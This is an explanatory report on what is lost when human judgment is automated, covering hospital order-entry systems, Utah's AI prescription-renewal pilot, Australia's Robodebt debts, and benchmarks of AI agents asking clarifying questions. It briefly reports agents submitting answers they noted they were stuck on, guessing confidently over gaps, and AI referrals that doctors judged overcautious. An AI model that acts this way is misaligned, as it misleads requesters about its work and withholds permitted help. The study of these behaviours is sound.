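Ross Koppel and colleagues (2005) looked for new errors that the software itself made possible. They interviewed, observed and surveyed staff at one large American teaching hospital for *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, and identified 22 ways its ordering system made mistakes more likely. Some doctors treated the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked as a guide to the usual dose, so if the screen offered 10 mg tablets, they assumed 10 mg was a normal dose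 even for a drug usually taken in larger amounts. To change a dose, doctors had to enter the new order and cancel the old one separately, and if they forgot to cancel, the patient stayed on both. A patient's medicines could also be spread over as many as 20 screens.

Koppel's team counted risks rather than injuries, relied heavily on junior doctors' memories, and had no comparison with paper orders, which also carry many risks. The tablet example still matters for anyone automating a request. A pharmacist will phone about a handwritten order with no dose, but has no obvious reason to query a legible, complete order for 10 mg chosen from a menu if that dose is plausible.

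### The rise in child deaths in Pittsburgh

Children's doses depend on weight and age, and an arithmetic mistake can produce a tenfold overdose. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes this error as both serious and common. Paediatric hospitals therefore had good reason to want software that calculates doses. In October 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced a commercial ordering system hospital-wide in six days.

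Yong Han and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, studied 1,942 children transferred to a hospital for specialist care. The death rate was 2.8 per cent in the 13 months before the hospital introduced computerized order entry and 6.6 per cent in the five months after. After adjustment for how ill the children were, the odds of death were about 3.3 times as high once the system was in use.

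At the hospital Han's team described, before the new system, staff who knew that a very sick child was on the way could order drugs before the ambulance arrived, and nurses could begin preparing them. Ordering ahead like this is a good example of articulation work. In the new system, nobody could enter an order until the child had arrived and a clerk had completed the registration. Entering an order took a minute or two, instead of a few seconds with a pen, and kept a doctor at the keyboard. The hospital had also moved critical drugs from the ward to a central pharmacy, and doctors and nurses spoke to each other less.

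The study can't separate these causes, and a few unusually bad weeks could affect results covering only five months. Other hospitals did not see the same rise. Mark Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) studied a children's intensive care unit in Seattle that had installed the same company's product. The death rate fell from 4.2 per cent in the 13 months before installation to 3.5 per cent in the 13 months after, a difference small enough to be chance. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome* found no significant change in mortality among intensive care patients over the age of 12. It also cites a study by Longhurst and colleagues at another children's hospital, where average monthly mortality fell by 20 per cent after the change, although the confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 40 per cent.

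*Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* reviewed 20 trials of electronic prescribing for children and found it largely successful. Of the 15 trials that measured errors, nine found significant reductions, four found smaller reductions that could have been due to chance, and two found small increases that could also have been due to chance. Three of the 20 trials suggested possible harms, and one found a significant rise in deaths.

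Preparation probably explains part of the difference between Pittsburgh and Seattle. Seattle had standard sets of intensive care orders ready when it switched, so a doctor could order a group of drugs together, whereas Pittsburgh's intensive care doctors had to enter orders one at a time. Han's team also followed only children arriving from elsewhere, who depended most on staff starting work before they arrived, while the Seattle team included every child in the unit. A similar delay could have harmed a few new arrivals in Seattle without showing up in the average.

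### Language models that draft directions

In an online pharmacy, technicians turn a doctor's shorthand into directions patients can follow, and a pharmacist checks the result before the drug goes out. Cristobal Pais and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Preventing Medication Direction Errors in Online Pharmacies*, tested a system at Amazon Pharmacy that drafts these directions for the technician. It extracts details such as the dose, route and frequency, combines them according to pharmacists' rules, and withholds the draft if an essential detail is missing or two details conflict. In live use, near misses fell by 33 per cent.

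A near miss here was a mistake that the pharmacy caught before the patient received the drug. The number of near misses would therefore also fall if pharmacists began to trust the neater drafts and missed more mistakes, but the more likely explanation is that the system prevented errors, as the researchers had designed it to do. Amazon kept both the technician and the pharmacist in the process.

### Utah's renewal pilot

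Utah has allowed an AI system to go further and renew prescriptions for patients who already take a drug, which American law doesn't ordinarily let software do. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Doctronic, the company behind the system, began offering renewals in January 2026.

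The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how Doctronic's system handles prescription renewals. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then looks up the prescription in a national database, and if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise, it asks the patient about the drug's purpose and effectiveness, side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

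The system can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. The state later removed two of the 192 drugs on the original list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeat, and a headache medicine containing butalbital. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of the company's doctors.

Doctors' checks shrink in stages. Utah has since approved a similar scheme for new acne prescriptions from another company, Nolla Health, with smaller numbers.

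| When a doctor reads the prescription | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Afterwards, a sample | 5 to 10 per cent a month | At least 10 per cent a month |

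The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the change to Doctronic's first stage, which tightens the rule considerably. Under the old rule, the company could have earned looser review through blood pressure tablets and then applied it to blood thinners. The company also needs the office's approval to move to the next stage. Seven months after the launch, doctors were still reading every renewal before it went out, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article also says that doctors check 10 per cent of cases in the second stage, but the agreement requires them to review every case.

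### What the first results show

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They thought 31 per cent of the referrals were overcautious. Out of every 100 requests, doctors agreed with about 65 or 66 renewals, questioned six or seven, and considered about nine referrals overcautious.

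The state also reports that 97 per cent of recommended renewals were found appropriate by at least one of two doctors. But the second doctor reviewed the cases that the first had questioned, and apparently nobody rechecked the renewals that the first had approved, so the second opinion could only raise the figure. The slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* offer a fairer comparison, which shows that the doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with one another. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

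The reviewers were also judging what the system had collected. In the methotrexate example, a doctor who saw only an accurate record of the old tablets might well have approved them. The state's *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026 considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The later slides list better access to records among the improvements to the pilot.

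In a three-month update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic also used a published medical risk scale to analyse cases in which its system and the doctors disagreed, and none of the reported cases ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit to mislead the system deliberately, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The lack of reported incidents is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. Even in hospitals, where staff are trained to report, incident reports capture only 0.2 to 6 per cent of medication events, according to figures that Nuckols and colleagues cite.

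Numbers of this size can't reveal much about rare disasters. EQUIP's figures imply that at most about one hospital order in 560 was potentially lethal. If dangerous renewals were equally common, the chance of finding none among n cases would be

(1 − 1/560)ⁿ.

There is a 64 per cent chance that 250 cases include no dangerous renewal, so even doctors who read them all carefully would probably find none. For 1,250 cases the chance is about 11 per cent. Renewals for stable patients are probably safer than hospital orders, which would make dangerous ones even rarer and harder to find. In the last stage, at least nine in ten renewals would go out without a doctor reading them.

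In a separate Utah pilot for psychiatric drugs, run by Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with more than 98 per cent of the first 250 decisions and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91 per cent is well below the first threshold, although the two pilots may count disagreements differently.

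### What a doctor adds to a renewal

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board had learned of the pilot only after it began. The signers argued that each renewal should include a new review of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse.

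Doctronic's proposal, by contrast, argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or by following a standard set of questions. If so, the software's interview may cover more than many patients are asked about now. Both accounts are probably true of some doctors. Knowing how often doctors change or refuse a renewal after a proper review would settle much of the argument, but neither the letter nor the proposal gives a figure.

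The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer for the first stage, but the board's objection applies mainly to later stages. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

In those later stages, the pharmacist is the only clinician who will see every renewal before the patient gets the drug. A pharmacist can also do things that the software can't, such as measuring a patient's blood pressure before handing over lisinopril, a blood pressure drug (Drug Topics, 2026). Busy pharmacists may not do so, particularly when the renewal looks like any other valid prescription.

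A doctor's name will still appear on every renewal, but under the agreement the state won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI system authorised. No particular doctor has to read any given renewal. Patients keep their right to sue, and the company must carry insurance or cover claims itself, so it has a financial reason to be careful. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures someone.

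In Nolla's acne pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, the system also chooses the treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the pilot covers eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A patient can usually stop using a cream before it does much damage, so a mistake that reaches the patient does far less harm than one with methotrexate. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

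## Robodebt: welfare debts raised without a caseworker

Until 2015, when a person's benefit record didn't match their tax record, staff at Centrelink, which pays Australia's welfare benefits, made enquiries before raising a debt. The government then replaced most of these enquiries with a calculation. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, sent debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed far less than it claimed or nothing.

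### How compliance officers checked a mismatch

Unemployment benefit in Australia depended on what a person earned each fortnight, so people with casual work had to report their earnings every two weeks. The tax office's records were less detailed, showing the total an employer had paid someone over a period that could be as long as the financial year.

Richard Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigated complaints about the scheme. His report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), describes how staff had previously compared the two records. Matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and compliance officers investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk. If there seemed to be an overpayment, an officer contacted the person and asked for payslips. If the payslips didn't arrive, the officer used legal powers to get payroll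 records from the employer, then entered the actual pay for each fortnight. The guidelines let officers spread a yearly figure evenly across the fortnights only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual fortnightly pay.

Many discrepancies had innocent explanations. A person might have told Centrelink they worked at "Maccas" when the tax record had the company's formal name, or an employer might have reported a student's separate holiday jobs as one long period of work. Between 2007 and 2010, 17 to 25 per cent of cases ended without a debt after the department contacted the person. But nobody looked at the other 280,000 discrepancies each year, because investigating them would have taken too much staff time.

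### What replaced the officers

In early 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, proposed to review every discrepancy since 2010–11. After a pilot, it had staff work through 100,000 cases under new rules from July 2015. They stopped asking employers for payroll records, and if a person did not reply within 21 days, the officer averaged the tax office's figure by hand. Software took over in July 2016, starting with about 1,000 cases. From September the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of cases its officers had investigated in a year.

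The software sent each letter to the person's online government account or last known address, asking them to confirm their income online. Former claimants had often moved or stopped checking the account. After a reminder, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, calculated how much benefit the person should have received, and issued a debt notice for the difference. It added a 10 per cent penalty if the person had not responded. Debt collectors could then pursue the debt.

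Replying did not always help. A casual security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S confirmed his yearly income because the figure was correct. The software averaged it and produced a debt of A$3,777.43, which later fell to zero.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found that much of this was predictable (overview extract reprinted by the law blog barnoldlaw, 2023, in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). In the pilot, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases. Staff had left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

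### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, which makes $26,000 over 13 fortnights. The job ends, and the worker claims benefit for the next 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, that a claimant can earn $100 before losing any of it, and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. For fortnightly earnings y between $100 and $1,100, the claimant should receive

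benefit = 500 − 0.5 × (y − 100).

The worker earned nothing while on benefit, so $500 a fortnight was correct and there is no debt. But if the employer gave the whole financial year as the period of employment, the software divides $26,000 by 26 and records earnings of $1,000 in every fortnight. The formula then gives a benefit of $50 instead of $500. The apparent overpayment is $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over the 13 fortnights, and the penalty raises the total to $6,435.

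Averaging can also hide a real debt. A student who receives benefits all year and fails to report $200 of earnings every other fortnight has been overpaid $50 each time, or $650 in total. Averaged over the year, the earnings come to $100 a fortnight, which is within the allowance, so the software finds no debt. Glenn asked how many debts averaging was likely to overstate and how many to understate, and learned that the department had never tried to estimate this.

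The worker's case is invented, but something very similar happened to a woman Glenn calls Ms H. She left a job in November 2010, moved, claimed benefit and told Centrelink she had stopped work. The tax record showed her in the job for the whole financial year, and in 2016 she received a debt notice for $5,874.53. The business had changed hands several times, so she could not get payslips. A compliance officer then looked at her case and wrongly decided she had worked there all year, although Centrelink's files contained a note from December 2010 in which the employer confirmed the date she left. Staff reduced the debt to zero in January 2017, after a debt collector had demanded immediate payment.

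In Glenn's report, the debts of six people fell on reassessment from a total of $20,597 to $1,717, a drop of 92 per cent. These people had complained to the Ombudsman, so their debts were probably less accurate than most.

### Why the debts were unlawful

The Social Security Act based a person's entitlement on what they actually earned in each fortnight, which averaged income alone does not show. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, the department responsible for welfare policy, had raised this concern in late 2014. According to the Commission's overview, the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change.

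This went beyond the ordinary loss of doubt that March and Simon call "uncertainty absorption", because it involved deliberate deception. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). The NACC found that one had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and that the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office in 2017.

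Glenn concluded in a 2017 report that the debts were accurate on the information the department had, and did not question whether averaging was legal. Ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was sound. Members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals set aside debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish them. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it.

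In 2019, two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The government's most senior legal adviser concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. In November the court made a similar declaration, and the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone.

By then 526,000 people had received debt notices, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. Some had taken out loans or drawn on their pension savings to pay. The Commission found that the debts had contributed to the suicides of two young men and was confident there had been other such deaths. In 2020 the government agreed to repay $746 million to about 381,000 people and write off debts totalling $1.751 billion. The budget package that introduced the scheme had been expected to save $1.7 billion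 over five years.

### What the missing caseworker caused

It is tempting to blame all of this on the software, but the year in which staff averaged by hand suggests otherwise.

| | Before July 2015 | July 2015 to mid-2016 | From September 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 cases a year | 100,000 cases | 20,000 letters a week |
| Who could ask the employer for pay records | A compliance officer, with legal powers | The person | The person |
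| If the person replied | An officer examined the evidence | An officer talked to them | They filled in an online form, and an officer looked only at some cases |
| If the person did not reply | The officer went to the employer | An officer averaged the yearly figure | The software averaged the yearly figure |

If the warehouse worker had missed the letter in late 2015, an officer following the new rules would have reached the same false debt of $5,850. The officers still handled every case, but they no longer had the authority to find out what someone had actually earned. Averaging would have been just as unlawful if an officer had done every calculation.

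Removing the officers made things worse in other ways. The department was sending 20,000 letters a week, contacting people about ten times as fast as when staff averaged by hand. The staff time needed for each debt had limited how often the department could repeat a mistake, even if nobody noticed it. People who replied also lost the chance to explain. Glenn points out that everyone who responded in the earlier phase had spoken to an officer who could listen, use judgement and tell them what to provide. One woman had payslips, a diary of her hours and a tax return, but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly pay online. The software calculated a debt of $2,203.24, which a specialist reduced to $332.21 after reading her payslips.

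Apart from the errors caused by averaging, the software sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice. Officers had previously cleared up such cases by looking up the company or asking the person. According to Information Age, the Commission concluded that the decision to remove human intervention "was a key factor in the harm it did".

From February 2017 the department brought staff back into more of the process. It put the phone number in its letters, tried to call people who had not responded, and passed a case to an officer if the person disputed any part of the assessment. But it kept using averaging. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 under the later versions of the scheme, so roughly four in five came after the department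 had made it easier to reach a person.

Glenn found it somewhat reassuring that about 20 per cent of the people contacted turned out to have no debt, much as under the old process. But the share should have risen, because officers had previously chosen the riskiest cases and the software added lower-risk ones. It may have stayed the same because the software raised debts against people who did not respond, whereas an officer would have contacted their employers.

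### From caseworkers' discretion to designers' discretion

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the best-known account of how front-line staff use their discretion. Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers effectively make policy, because with vague rules and too many cases they must decide how to treat each person. He also described how overworked staff ration their time, fall back on routines and favour the clients who are easiest to deal with.

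"From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, 2002) describes what happens to this discretion when agencies computerize. In the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines, staff first began working through forms on a screen, and software then took over nearly all the individual decisions. Discretion passed to the people who designed the systems and turned the law into code.

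Robodebt fits this account well. Someone had to decide what a missing reply meant, and the software applied that decision to everyone who didn't reply. The remaining front-line staff often just directed people to the website. Many of the files Glenn's office saw included an instruction for staff to refer the customer to their online account.

A designer's mistake spreads much further than a caseworker's, but it is easier to correct, since changing one rule changes every later decision. Somebody has to report the mistake, though, and front-line staff are often the first to see it. In February 2017 a Centrelink employee emailed the head of the department to warn of "a very dramatic change" in how it assessed income and calculated debts, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The scheme continued for almost three more years.

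### The case for automating the work

The old process was slow and uneven. Officers had time for only 20,000 cases, so someone who had been overpaid might have to repay the money or might never hear about it. Staff also contradicted one another. Some said only payslips counted as evidence, although the department had always accepted bank statements when payslips were unavailable.

Caseworkers can also be biased. For "Deciding to Discipline" (2009), Sanford Schram, Joe Soss and colleagues gave invented case files to welfare case managers in Florida. Adding something discreditable to a file made the case managers more likely to recommend cutting a black or Latina client's benefit, but not a white client's. The researchers also looked at real penalties and found the same pattern consistently for black clients but less clearly for Latina clients. A fixed rule that ignores names and ethnicity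 would avoid this bias, but it can still treat groups unequally, as averaging did to people with irregular work.

Automation can also make it easier to receive help. In *Robodebt*, Moynihan gives the example of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which can renew some people's cover automatically from existing records. If the system renews someone's cover by mistake, the state pays for care it needn't have covered, whereas a wrong debt notice takes money from a person who may have none to spare.

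The two kinds of error don't need the same safeguards. Software could close a case when the two records name the same employer, which would save officers a good deal of time, but leave an officer to establish the facts before raising a debt. The welfare group Economic Justice Australia took a similar view in evidence to a Senate committee, saying that data matching should only be a starting point for further investigation by compliance officers (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2022). Using officers this way would have cost more per case than Robodebt did, and the department would probably have had to let many small discrepancies go.

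### Fixed rules and AI agents

Robodebt was rule-based software, not an AI agent. It had no language model, made no plans and could not choose a different method for an unusual case. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission as calling it "extremely rigid" because it would keep applying the same rules until a person changed them.

An agent might have handled several of the cases in Glenn's report better. It could have recognised "Maccas", found the 2010 note in Ms H's file, or asked Mr S whether he had worked every fortnight. But it would have needed access to those files and an instruction to look for evidence that the person did not owe money. An agent whose goal was to recover as much as possible might not have looked for that evidence.

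Robodebt is relevant to AI agents mainly because of how its software filled a gap. When it lacked the fortnightly figures, it used an average and passed the result on as a debt, and the notice did not explain how the software had calculated it. An agent that chooses 24 months as the meaning of "old" accounts fills a gap in a similar way. With Robodebt, investigators could at least find a single written rule and show that it was wrong. An agent may fill the same gap differently from one case to the next, which would spare some people but make the fault harder to trace.

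### Settlements and reforms up to 2026

The government first settled a class action over the scheme for $112 million, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. The Royal Commission later uncovered information that this settlement had not taken into account, and lawyers for the group appealed. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a further $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which gives an average of $3,800 each. Payments that need an individual assessment will not start until mid-2028.

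Changes to the rules for automated decisions have been slower. In 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. They included a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, a clear way to seek a review, published business rules that independent experts could examine, and a body to audit automated decisions. Public consultation on the framework ended in January 2025. By November 2026 the government had not said when it would publish a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, had introduced a separate bill in September that would require agencies to tell people when software had made a decision, explain it and let them ask for a review.

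It is also hard to know where agencies use such software. Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, checked the websites of 23 agencies for *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* and found that only 17 per cent disclosed automated decision-making in the information they must publish. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms should protect individual rights better, but that they do little about the deeper reasons governments build such schemes.

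In some current systems, a person takes part but can't correct the result. Tin Tức describes a study by the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, of a tool that decides how much home care older people receive. The study found that the tool often underestimated what people needed. The rules don't allow the human assessor on each case to change a wrong result.

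## Do AI agents ask when a request is ambiguous?

An AI agent can stop partway through a job to ask the requester a clarifying question, whereas Robodebt's software could only fill a gap with an average. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how often agents ask and how much asking helps.

### How researchers test agents

The researchers take a task that agents can already complete and remove part of the instructions or make it vague. They give the agent a tool for asking questions of a second language model, which plays the requester and has the full instructions. They then check whether the agent notices the gap, asks a question that fills it and completes the task. For comparison, they also run the agent with the full instructions, and with the altered instructions but nobody to ask.

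In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 altered tasks by removing details from existing tasks or making them vague. The originals came from three collections covering office work, software repair and the use of online tools. "List our top customers by revenue" might become "list our top customers", which could also mean the customers who order most often. Vague wording could be especially difficult for agents. An agent might notice that a file name was missing, but when the name was replaced with "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. The finance director's "old" accounts are vague in the same way.

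These tests are easier than real office work because the simulated requester has the answers and replies immediately. They also measure only clarification, since an agent gets a full score for working out what the requester meant.

### Models that guessed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 reports of faults in open-source software. A language model cut each report down to a summary, removing much of the code and many of the error messages. The agent then received either the full report or the summary, at random. Ideally, it would ask questions only when it received a summary.

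The models almost never asked for clarification unless encouraged to. The researchers therefore tried instructions of different strengths, from telling the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear to telling it that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Mild instruction: summaries it didn't ask about | Mild: full reports it asked about | Strong: summaries it didn't ask about | Strong: full reports it asked about |
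|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The strong instruction helped Sonnet 4 a good deal, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything, including reports with nothing missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it repairs software about as well as Sonnet 4, so strong programming ability does not guarantee that a model will ask.

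When the researchers required the models to ask questions, Sonnet 4's were good enough for it to reach 89 per cent of the success rate it had with full reports. The Sonnet models looked through the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about things they couldn't find there. Qwen asked roughly six, some of which it could have answered from the code.

Pu and colleagues tested newer models from late 2025 and found that how often the same model asked for clarification could vary with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79 per cent of its runs on office tasks but only 11 per cent of its runs on software repair. GPT-5.2 asked in more than 80 per cent of runs on every kind of task, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked on software tasks.

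The researchers also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the requester's availability. In 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when told the requester was waiting to answer and 124 when told the requester was a busy executive. Asking raised its partial-credit score by 26 points in the first case and 17 in the second. It kept about two thirds of the benefit with less than half as many questions, so it was somewhat able to pick out the questions that mattered.

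### Gaps that appear during the work

For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half software repairs. They hid about four gaps in the information for each task, most of which an agent would discover only after starting. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a stop has to be. An agent can't complete a task without filling every gap, and the researchers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing.

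In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it had just the written request. An agent required to ask all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of these gaps.

Opus 4.6 completed 91 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but 39 per cent when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86 to 5 per cent. Part of the fall comes from having to ask about several gaps in the same task. An agent with a 61 per cent chance of asking about each gap, independently, would ask about all four in only 14 per cent of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts about 36 per cent of the time, which is close to Opus 4.6's 39 per cent. Agents would do much better on a request with a single gap.

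The GPT models mostly acted on a wrong belief without noticing that there was anything to ask. Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45 per cent of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. All the models found fewer of the gaps in software tasks than Opus 4.6 found in database tasks. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models fall back on their extensive knowledge of general programming practice.

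Newer models do far better. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, as of early December 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex completes 4 per cent of all tasks and Opus 4.6 completes 38 per cent. GPT-6 Astra completes 65 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 77 per cent and the leading model, Muse Wonder 1.0, 80 per cent. Opus 4.6's leaderboard score is well above the 24 per cent implied by the original paper, so the leaderboard figures are comparable only with one another.

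The researchers chose tasks that at least one model could complete about 85 per cent of the time with full information, so the best models may now perform almost as well when they have to ask. But every agent is told in its instructions that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that it should use the tool when stuck. In addition, two thirds of the tasks are public, and developers may have trained their models on similar ones.

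### Asking first and then building

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on bigger jobs, adapted from 100 commissions on the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, with no limit on the number of rounds, then built the software without further contact.

GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every test in 6 per cent of jobs when it couldn't ask questions, 49 per cent after asking and 75 per cent with the complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models after asking, at 67 per cent. The researchers had told the agents to clarify important details, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have asked unprompted.

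An agent can also misunderstand the answer it gets. In a separate run, Li and colleagues questioned each agent about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, agents were wrong about 3 to 6 per cent of the requirements the client had fully explained.

| Experiment and model | Full instructions | Gaps, nobody to ask | Gaps, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
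| Pu and colleagues, office tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% |
| Pu and colleagues, software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| Trinh and colleagues, database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | Near zero | 39% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software repair, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | Near zero | 9% |
| Li and colleagues, new software, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 6% | 49% |

Tasks and scoring differ between rows, and Pu's team and Trinh's team gave each agent three attempts. In every row, though, an agent that could ask did worse than one given the full instructions from the start. A requester who can easily add a date or a file name should do so, even if the agent is good at asking.

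### When the answer arrives too late

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing fact at set points during more than 6,000 runs, rather than waiting for agents to ask.

In the tasks with online tools, agents given an unclear goal succeeded 40 per cent of the time if they never got the missing fact. If they got it a tenth of the way through the work, they succeeded 78 per cent of the time, almost as often as with full instructions. Getting it three tenths of the way through lowered their success rate to 50 per cent, and by seven tenths it made no difference. Timing mattered less when the agents were missing a data source, and learning of it halfway through still helped slightly. Agents that learned of it near the end did worse than those that never did. Some of these figures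 come from only a few tasks.

In 300 sessions, the researchers then let three models decide for themselves whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through, and Sonnet 4.5's came about halfway through. By then, an answer about the goal would have had little value.

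### How often agents stop in everyday use

Developers can see what their agents do outside experiments. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed about 500,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The analysis counted turns, each covering the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted in 7.1 per cent.

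Only 13 per cent of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent), which can also settle what the user meant. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and perhaps Claude should have asked in some of those cases.

New users interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

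These data cover one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping. They also don't show how often Claude guessed when it should have asked, because nobody knew what each user wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### Agents that invented the missing data

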